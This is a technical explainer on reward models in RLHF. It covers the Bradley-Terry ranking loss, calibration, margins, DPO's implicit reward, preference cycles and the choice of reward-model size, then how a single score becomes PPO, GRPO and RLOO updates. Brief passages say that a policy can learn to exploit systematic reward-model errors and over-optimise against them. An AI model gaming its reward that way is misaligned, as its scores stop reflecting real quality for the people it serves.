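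If instead the labellers all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy is the agreement rate itself, 73%. Real data probably lie somewhere in between. InstructGPT's reward model could have been near its limit or more than ten points below it, and the agreement rate alone can't settle which. (Larger reward models often get closer, as the next section discusses.)

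### Setting the zero point and the scale

As in OpenAI's summarisation project, Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged 0. A positive score then means, roughly, that an answer is better than a typical human-written one. This is only approximate because a single shift for all prompts can't correct differences between prompts. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt would remove those differences, but it requires a reference answer for every prompt.

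Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a variance of 1, which kept the scale consistent each time they retrained the reward model. Rescaling keeps the order of the scores but changes the probability that a given gap implies. If the original standard deviation was 2, a gap of 1 becomes 0.5, and the probability falls from σ(1) ≈ 0.73 to σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Recovering the original probability requires multiplying the rescaled gap by 2. The KL penalty also becomes twice as strong relative to the reward unless the developer adjusts β.

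Ratings can tie comparison scores to an external scale. Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, and used them as fixed points to fit a curve that converts comparison scores to the 1–5 scale. Two ways of turning comparisons into scores gave nearly identical results with these fixed points, differing by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. A small set of well-agreed ratings could also set the scale for a reward model whose scores have to meet a fixed threshold.

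### Calibration

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, among pairs with a score gap of 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. To check calibration, a developer groups held-out pairs by score gap and plots the accuracy in each group against the curve σ(gap).

Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the gap but didn't follow the curve, and they call their models under-calibrated. They suspect the cause is the validation data, which compared 241 different pairs of summary sources, while the training data compared 47. This is plausible, since a gap that is right for familiar summaries may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

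They also broke down accuracy by the confidence that labellers had recorded. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Recorded level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.5 | 71.8 | 67.4 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 70.4 | 76.5 |

Huang and colleagues treat level 1 as very low confidence and have no explanation for the high accuracy there. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9, with a tie at 5. That would explain why level 5 is missing and why accuracy falls towards the middle from both sides. If so, the reward model is most accurate where people had clear preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

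### Adding a margin

The ordinary ranking loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Llama 2 added a margin m, which is larger when the labeller's preference is stronger:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

In the example with scores 1.5 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.693 and the push from 0.269 to 0.5. The two scores would have to be one point further apart to bring the loss back to 0.313. In Lambert's example, responses rated 5 and 2 could have a margin of 3.

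The margin adds information that binary labels leave out, but it also widens the gaps between scores, so σ(r_c − r_r) no longer estimates how often people prefer one response over the other. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as training scaled up. One possible reason is that the model can learn which preferences are strong from a large dataset without the margin, since people agree more often when one response is much better.

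### The reward inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues used a log-ratio formula to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. DPO applies this formula to the policy π and the frozen reference model π₀, so the *implicit reward* is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The formula also includes a term c(x), which cancels in the ranking loss because both responses answer the same prompt. DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities until the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones under this reward.

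The trained policy can also score responses, using the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. Huang and colleagues compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models, using the same data in the same order, the same learning rate and β = 0.05. The implicit reward had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes, and this held across four random seeds.

They suggest several reasons. The ordinary loss applies only at the end token, while DPO's loss involves the probability of every token and includes an extra parameter, β. A small change in a scalar head's weights can also change the score by a large amount, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With β = 0.05, a score gap of 1 requires the log ratios of the two summaries to differ by 20. A typical pair has roughly 60 tokens, so each token's probability has to change by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

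The experiment covers one task and one setting of β, and the researchers didn't tune the learning rate separately for DPO. It shows that the two kinds of reward can generalise differently even though the same formula connects them. It doesn't show that DPO produces worse policies, because a policy can write good answers without being good at judging them.

### Objections to the Bradley–Terry model

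If response A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that a reward model therefore can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. A reader might prefer A to B for its accuracy and B to C for its clarity, but C to A because A is too long.

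Pooled data can contain cycles even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks the responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices. It replaces the usual single ranking plus noise with a mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings, which predicts the choices better.

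Pukdee and colleagues show that when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data and a flexible enough network produces the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about as close to their target whether or not the data fitted the model. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points when the data didn't fit, compared with 2.8 when they did.

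If labellers prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time, the closest fit gives all three the same score, which seems reasonable because none of them is best. But this result depends on labellers comparing all three pairs equally often. If they rarely compare C with A, the fit gives A the highest score, and the policy learns a preference that comes from the choice of pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate sources. Pairing answers from a strong model with independently written answers from a weak one meets this condition. Making the chosen response by editing the rejected one strongly violates it, so the model may fit such data poorly.

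Other models can represent cycles. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds on, assigns a score s(y, y′) to a pair of responses, with s(y′, y) = −s(y, y′). A single response then has no score of its own, so reinforcement learning needs other responses to compare it with. Another option is a reward model that predicts a probability distribution over quality levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this approach.

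Disagreement between people is harder to handle than cycles. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the usual reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. They assume each user has their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses A over B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where u is how much the user values a response, from 0 to 1, and k is how reliably choices follow those values.

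Suppose a user chooses response A over response B with probability σ(5d), where σ is the logistic function and d is how much more the user values A. If 80% of users value A more by 0.2 and the other 20% value B more by 1, A wins about 59% of comparisons, even though users value B more on average. A would also win about 59% if every user valued it more by 0.07. If each user supplies one anonymous comparison, no training method can distinguish these two populations.

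Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF can lose more than necessary. They measure the ratio between the average value of the best possible policy and that of the policy a method produces. In the worst case, this ratio is at least about k/2 for any method that gets one comparison per user. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half of its direct comparisons against any alternative, achieves this bound. RLHF's worst case is at least about k without a KL constraint and can grow exponentially in k with a KL constraint. One reason is that a response's score depends on which other responses people compared it with. These are worst cases over every possible population, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

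*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify hidden groups of labellers with different preferences, and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. InstructGPT's labellers produced such rankings, but the pairwise loss treats each pair separately and doesn't use information about which pairs came from the same labeller. Keeping the full rankings and a labeller identifier takes almost no extra effort and lets a developer check later whether low accuracy comes from careless labels or from labellers who want different things.

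## Choosing the size of the reward model

A scalar head and a ranking loss work the same way on a network of 400 million parameters as on one of 175 billion, so the developer has to choose a size. In the best-known case, InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. This is the standard example of how a reward model can be much smaller than the policy, although the same reward model was more than four times as large as the smallest policy.

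The researchers also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which could reach a lower validation loss. But their training was less stable, which made them a worse starting point for the value model. Using models this large for both reward and value would also have greatly increased the computation needed for reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

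Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for that last comparison, so it is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The instability may also have been specific to their set-up, because other researchers have since trained reward models with 70 billion parameters.

### What a larger reward model costs

Running a transformer takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition. For a prompt and response of 1,000 tokens in total, scoring takes:

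2 × 6×10⁹ × 1,000 = 1.2×10¹³ operations with 6 billion parameters

2 × 175×10⁹ × 1,000 = 3.5×10¹⁴ operations with 175 billion parameters

The larger reward model needs 29 times as much computation to score a response, but scoring is only one part of reinforcement learning. The policy also generates the response, the reference model computes the probabilities of its tokens for the KL penalty, and the value model makes its predictions. The policy and the value model then train on the result, which takes about six operations per parameter per token.

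Memory also depends on which networks are training. In 16-bit precision, a frozen network needs 2 bytes per parameter. A network in training typically needs about 16 bytes with Adam, the optimiser used for InstructGPT, because memory must also hold gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. The table applies these rules of thumb to a 175-billion-parameter policy, assuming one update per response and leaving out memory for intermediate results.

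| | Reward and value models 6B | Reward model 175B, value model 6B | Reward and value models 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in all four networks | 362 billion | 531 billion | 700 billion |
| Memory | 3.3 TB | 3.6 TB | 6.3 TB |
| Operations per 1,000 tokens | 1.8×10¹⁵ | 2.1×10¹⁵ | 3.5×10¹⁵ |

Most of the extra memory and computation comes from enlarging the value model. Enlarging only the reward model adds about 10% to the memory and 19% to the computation, while enlarging both models nearly doubles the total. InstructGPT's value model started from its reward model, so the two had to be the same size. A developer who starts the value model from a smaller network, or uses an algorithm without a value model, can use a much larger reward model within the same memory and computation limits.

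Training the reward model also takes compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data and a 70-billion-parameter one took 1,280 GPU-hours to train. Each of the paper's reinforcement learning runs, with an 8-billion-parameter policy, took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Training the small reward model therefore took little compute by comparison, while training the large one took more than the run it would have been used for.

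### Whether judging is easier than writing

A small reward model may be enough if, as Leike and colleagues assume, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. A reward model also processes all the tokens of a 300-token response in one pass, which uses the hardware much more efficiently than the 300 consecutive passes a policy needs to write them.

The main objection is that a policy can't learn a distinction the reward model misses. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one get the same score, the score doesn't push the policy towards the correct one. Leike and colleagues were also writing about human evaluators, who can take as long as they need, whereas a scalar reward model has a fixed number of blocks and can't write out intermediate steps. If a policy reasons for two thousand tokens and then shows only its answer, checking that answer in one pass may be harder than finding it.

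*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a distinction that reward models missed. A user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other response is a fluent explanation with false details, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward models strongly preferred the second response. People wrote both responses for the test, so the text may have been unlike the training data, but even the 52-billion-parameter model made a few confident errors of this kind.

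Random errors in a reward model's scores partly cancel out over many thousands of updates, but a policy can learn to exploit systematic ones. Two reward models with 70% accuracy can therefore train very different policies.

### How accuracy changes with size

Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes on the same summary comparisons. The table shows their accuracy on Reddit summaries and on news summaries, which were not in the training data. The last two columns split the Reddit results by the labellers' recorded confidence, again treating level 5 as a tie.

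| Parameters | Reddit | News | Strong preferences (levels 1 / 9) | Near ties (levels 4 / 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | 62.7% | 69.3% / 69.4% | 58.0% / 56.3% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 66.5% | 75.8% / 74.4% | 56.2% / 57.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 68.6% | 79.5% / 76.5% | 58.9% / 58.1% |

Accuracy on Reddit summaries rose by 4.1 points with the first increase in size and by 2.0 with the second, or about 2.8 and 1.5 points per doubling. Nearly all of the improvement was on pairs where people had a clear preference. On near ties, the largest model did only one or two points better than the smallest, probably because people agreed too little for a model to learn much from their choices. The overall average therefore understates how much a larger model helps when people have a clear preference.

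The smallest model agreed with GPT-3.5, which Huang and colleagues used as an outside judge, on only about 40% of pairs, which is below chance. The two larger models agreed with it on 72.6% and 76.7% of pairs. But on one batch of the validation data, the smallest model scored higher than the largest, 77.1% to 74.5%.

Bai and colleagues tested a much wider range, with seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. On their conversation data, each fourfold increase in size raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. The trends were less regular on some other data, including the OpenAI summary comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, so the slowdown in the table may be specific to summaries.

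Accuracy depends on the reward model's size much more in some subjects than in others. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a series of open reward models on the same 26 million comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2. In every section of this benchmark except ties, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The first four rows of the table show the Skywork models built on Qwen3, and the last two show Malik and colleagues' reward models built on Llama 3.1.

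| Reward model | Factuality | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 58.2 | 71.6 | 40.0 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 65.8 | 72.7 | 45.0 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.3 | 73.2 | 46.2 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.8 | 77.0 | 49.1 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 74.3 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 81.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 88.4 |

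The factuality score rose by 21.6 points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, while the maths score rose by only 5.4. This supports the worry that a reward model can't penalise an answer for inventing a bridge's engineer if it has no information about who designed the bridge. A larger network can store more facts from pretraining, and training on comparisons teaches facts slowly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model also did much better on factuality than the 8-billion one, but slightly worse on safety and following precise instructions.

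The base model also matters a lot for maths. In the maths column, even the smallest Qwen3 model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two groups differ in training data, but Malik and colleagues also found that their reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat their 70-billion-parameter ones at maths. For a maths assistant, changing the base model could therefore be more useful than making the reward model ten times larger.

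### What the policy gains

Ivison and colleagues tested whether a larger reward model produces a better policy. They trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one reward model on the UltraFeedback comparisons and another on a larger mixture of datasets. Before using the reward models for PPO, they measured each one's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and had it pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy.

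| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | Grade-school maths after PPO | All tests after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model was 12.6 points more accurate than the smaller one, and the responses it picked scored 4.2 points higher. But after PPO, the policy's average was only 0.6 points higher with the larger model. The smaller one had already produced 90% of the gain over the starting policy's average of 56.8. Most of the extra improvement came from grade-school maths, where the policy's score rose by five points. Training the policy on problems from that maths test's training set, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, raised its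 score from 46% to 62%.

The same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy gave similar results. The policy's average score rose from 61.3 to 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and to 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model for the best result, but add that a 13-billion-parameter one does almost as well for those with limited computing resources.

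The 13-billion-parameter reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst policy of the four. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. A developer shouldn't choose a reward model's size by its RewardBench rank.

Very small reward models seem to do more harm. Bai and colleagues trained policies of all seven sizes twice, once against a 52-billion-parameter reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on another 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a separate half of the comparisons. This evaluation model may share some errors with the large one used in training, and so favour the policies trained against it. Bai and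 colleagues also found that larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. Two of Huang and colleagues' PPO runs with a 1-billion-parameter policy and reward model ended in summaries with the words run together, although the small policy may also have contributed.

These results are compatible if accuracy matters a lot up to some level and much less beyond it. Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments fit this explanation. Nine of their reward models were built from the same line of models as the policy and trained on suitable data. They scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, and the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Three deliberately bad reward models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model may have been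 accurate enough for the policies of its time that a larger one would have made little difference.

### Small reward models with better data

Small reward models have improved quickly. The 1.7-billion-parameter model by Liu and colleagues averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, while INF-ORM, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, averaged 73.8. The small model scored higher on five of the seven. It scored lower on RewardBench (90.3 against 95.1) and on RewardBench 2 (68.3 against 76.5), where it was eight points behind on factuality. It can replace the large model for some purposes, but it is a risky choice for training a policy that answers factual questions.

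Most of the progress came from better data. An earlier Skywork reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 69.1, and the new one of the same size averages 85.8, a gain of 16.7 points. With the new data, increasing the size of the Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added only 8.4 points.

Liu and colleagues had people check labels with search engines and other tools, then used the checked examples to guide language models that labelled far more pairs. Adding millions of unchecked pairs brought almost no improvement. With about 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model was already better than the earlier 70-billion one. On a separate set of human judgements, the new models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters agreed with people 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the time, so size still helped. (The largest of these three was built on Llama and the others on Qwen3,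 which may account for part of the difference.)

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, used even smaller models, encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters. The encoder takes both responses as input, followed by a sentence with a blank, which it fills with the number of the better response. Pan trained a separate model for each subject and compared these models on RewardBench with a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.

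| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One general model, 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 reward model, 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

On reasoning (maths and code), the 400-million-parameter specialist matched a model 175 times its size. But the comparison favours the specialists, because they process both responses together, while the large model has to score each one separately. A real system would also need a way to choose the right specialist for each prompt. The general model avoids this problem, but its average was nearly eleven points lower.

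The specialists would also need changes before they could train a policy, because they compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Pan didn't test them in reinforcement learning and had other uses in mind, such as filtering data or choosing between responses while a system is running. In those uses, the model keeps running for as long as the system does, so using a small one saves much more computation than it would in one training run.

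### Reward models from the policy's own lineage

A reward model's size may matter less than which model it was trained from. In their PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues trained a policy starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a supervised fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by the Allen Institute for AI. Some of their reward models also started from a Tulu model, and others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same pretrained model. All these models had the same size, tokenizer and original pretraining, and differed only in their later training.

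| Reward model's starting point | Comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu, some with Skywork added | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama Instruct were the most accurate and the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they were the worst for PPO. They raised the policy's average score from 54.1 by at most 2.3 points, while the Tulu reward models in the first row raised it by at least 5.4. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that developers should copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe rather than its weights.

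The experiments don't explain the effect, but one clue is that reward models tend to rank responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models do. When a reward model picks the best of 16 responses, this preference can do little harm because all of them come from the starting policy. During PPO, the policy can change its writing to suit the reward model, and a preference for Llama Instruct's style may lead it to adopt features that don't improve its answers. The second row of the table suggests that the training prompts matter as well. The policy was trained on Tulu prompts, and it improved less when the reward model had been trained only on Skywork data.

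Liu and colleagues' results limit how far this finding applies. They trained two policies, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Qwen2.5 7B, against the same four reward models. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks of open-ended requests.

| Reward model | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 31.6 | 45.9 |
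| Older Skywork, Gemma 2, 27 billion | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Reward models gained about half a point at most from sharing a family with the policy. The new Llama reward model beat the new Qwen3 one by 2.7 points with the Llama policy and by 2.1 points with the Qwen policy. The older Llama reward model made the Llama policy worse and the Qwen policy better. The new 4-billion-parameter model beat the older 27-billion one with both policies, although Liu and colleagues took the prompts from their own comparison data, which may have favoured the new models.

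Malik and colleagues averaged scores on nine tasks from the Tulu 3 evaluation suite, while Liu and colleagues used only open-ended requests. A reward model from another family might improve the style of a policy's answers without making them more accurate. Llama and Qwen are also broad families, whereas the effect that Malik and colleagues found depends on a model's later training. A developer has good reason to start the reward model from the policy's own line of checkpoints, but a much better reward model from elsewhere is still worth trying.

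### A procedure for choosing

1. **Choose the starting model first.** The safest default is the policy's own supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, or a smaller model trained with the same recipe. For a policy of about 8 billion parameters, a reward model of the same size costs little compared with reinforcement learning.

2. **Set an upper limit from the cost of the whole run.** This means adding up the memory and computation for all four networks and counting the value model separately. If only the value model makes a larger reward model unaffordable, the two can have different sizes.

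3. **Train two or three sizes on the same comparisons.** Each size should have several random seeds. The test pairs should come from the current policy, and the developer should look separately at the subjects that matter and at pairs with clear human preferences.

4. **Decide whether to spend more on size or on data.** If accuracy on clear preferences still rises with size by more than it varies between seeds, a larger model is worth considering. If it has levelled off, checking labels is probably a better use of the money. Weak results on factual questions are a stronger argument for a larger model than weak results on style.

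5. **Compare the policies.** The developer should run short reinforcement learning trials with the smallest acceptable reward model and the next size up, adjusting the KL penalty for each. People or tests with known answers should then judge the policies, because each reward model will tend to favour the policy trained on it. This step is especially important for very large policies, since the largest in the later experiments had 52 billion parameters.

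6. **Check the size again as the policy improves.** Good responses are harder to tell apart. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models had 74% accuracy on responses from their first model, 70% on the best of several samples, and 67% on responses from policies trained with RLHF. A reward model that was large enough at the start may no longer be large enough for the next round.

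## Turning one score into policy updates

Suppose the policy writes a five-token response whose last token is the end token, and the reward model scores it 2.0. The training algorithm must then compute how much to raise or lower the probability of each token. Algorithms differ mainly in how they divide the score among the tokens and what they compare it with.

### The reward at each token

The score arrives once, at the end token. Every token also carries a KL deduction, which depends on how far the policy's probability for that token has moved from the reference model's. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model to solve maths problems, gives the standard formula:

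rₜ = sₜ − β log(π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ))

Here sₜ is r(x, y) at the end token and 0 everywhere else. The policy π and the reference model π₀ both compute the probability of yₜ from the prompt and the earlier tokens. With β = 0.05, the five rewards might be:

| Token | Log ratio | KL term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
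| 4 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 5 (end) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

They sum to 1.97. At the third token, a log ratio of 0.4 means the policy gives the token about 1.5 times the reference model's probability. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it less probability than the reference model does. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the total log ratio is the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the bonuses can't outweigh the deductions on average.

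The penalty is small in this example. At this β, which Huang and colleagues also used, a response has to be e²⁰ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model before the penalty reaches one point of score.

The penalty also doesn't preserve all of the starting model's abilities. InstructGPT's policies got worse at some public tests, including translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to text from its pretraining data. This greatly reduced the declines, and labellers liked the answers as much as before.

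### From rewards to a change in the weights

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes all the reinforcement learning algorithms below, move the policy's weights in the direction

Σ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

where the sum runs over the tokens. The gradient ∇ log π(yₜ) is the direction that makes token yₜ more likely. A positive Aₜ moves the weights that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

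The simplest choice for Aₜ is the sum of the rewards from token t onward, which is about 2 for all five tokens. The update would then make all five more likely, even if the policy's responses to this prompt usually score 3 and this one was worse than usual. With enough samples, the better responses would still become more likely overall, but each update would be very noisy.

Subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward reduces this noise. The difference is called the *advantage*. As Lambert explains, a baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged. This is because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so they can't all rise together.

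### The value model in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, takes its baseline from a value model. Four networks contribute to each update:

| Network | Output for the five-token response | Updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Five token probabilities | Yes |
| Reference model | Five token probabilities | No |
| Reward model | One score | No |
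| Value model | Five predictions of the reward still to come | Yes |

The value model learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the reward that followed, including the KL terms. Developers often initialize it from the reward model, which already has a head with one output and has been trained to score this kind of text.

At first, its predictions are the reward model's scores at each token, which are almost always negative before the end token and can be very inaccurate. Huang and colleagues still say, citing earlier work, that starting this way can greatly improve the first updates. They also rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which removes any error that all the predictions share. The main alternative is to start from the supervised fine-tuned model with a new random head. According to Lambert, the choice can greatly affect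 performance.

PPO computes advantages with a method called generalised advantage estimation. Let Vₜ be the value model's prediction just before token t, with a value of 0 after the end token. The method first computes how much each token changed the outlook:

δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

It then works backwards from the end, passing part of each later change to the tokens before it:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Huang and colleagues use γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The table shows the method applied to the five-token response, using invented predictions, and the last column gives the result for λ = 1.

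| Token | Reward | Vₜ | δₜ | Aₜ (λ = 0.95) | Aₜ (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.844 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 1.2 | −0.395 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 1.141 | 1.175 |
| 4 | −0.005 | 1.5 | 0.295 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| 5 (end) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The third token gets the largest advantage because the predicted reward rose from 0.8 to 1.5 when the policy wrote it. The second token lowered the predicted reward, but its advantage is still positive because the prediction rose again afterwards. With λ = 0, each token would get only its own δₜ, so the second token would become less likely. With λ = 1, each token's advantage would be the total reward that followed minus the reward predicted before the token was written.

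With λ = 0.95, the weight of a later change halves about every 13.5 tokens. In a 53-token summary, the change at the end token has a weight of about 7% at the first token. In a 300-token response, that weight is less than one in a million. The updates for early tokens in a long response therefore depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions, and errors in those predictions make the updates wrong.

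### Clipping the update

Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice, and Huang and colleagues make four passes over each batch of 512 responses. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρₜ, the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token, PPO maximises

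min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)

where clip limits the ratio to the given range. Suppose the third token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it, and ε = 0.2. Its advantage is positive, so the updates raise its probability. Once that passes 0.36, the ratio is above 1.2, the objective becomes flat, and this token stops contributing to the update. For a token with a negative advantage, the updates would stop when its probability fell below 0.24. If updates for other tokens push a probability the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so training can still correct it.

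The ratio compares the current policy with the policy at the start of the batch, while the KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference model, which stays fixed. On the first gradient step, every ratio should be exactly 1. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout because its randomness would alter the ratios before the weights change.

### Using other responses as the baseline

*DeepSeekMath* points out that a value model takes memory and computation, and that it may be hard to train one to make accurate predictions at every token when only the last token has a score. The average score of several responses to the same prompt is a baseline that takes less memory and computation.

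Suppose the policy writes four responses, which score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, builds on REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. It compares each response with the average of the others:

2.0 − (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 1.33

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation:

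(2.0 − 1.0)/0.612 = 1.63

This uses the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation, which divides the squared differences by three instead of four, would give 1.41.

| Score | Leave-one-out advantage | Group-normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Lambert shows that the leave-one-out advantage equals G/(G − 1) times the difference between the response's score and the group mean, where G is the number of responses in the group. Apart from this constant, the two formulas differ only in that one divides by the standard deviation.

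Both methods suit a reward model trained on comparisons. The ranking loss lets scores shift by a different amount for each prompt, and subtracting the prompt's average score removes the shift. In PPO, the value model has to learn the shift.

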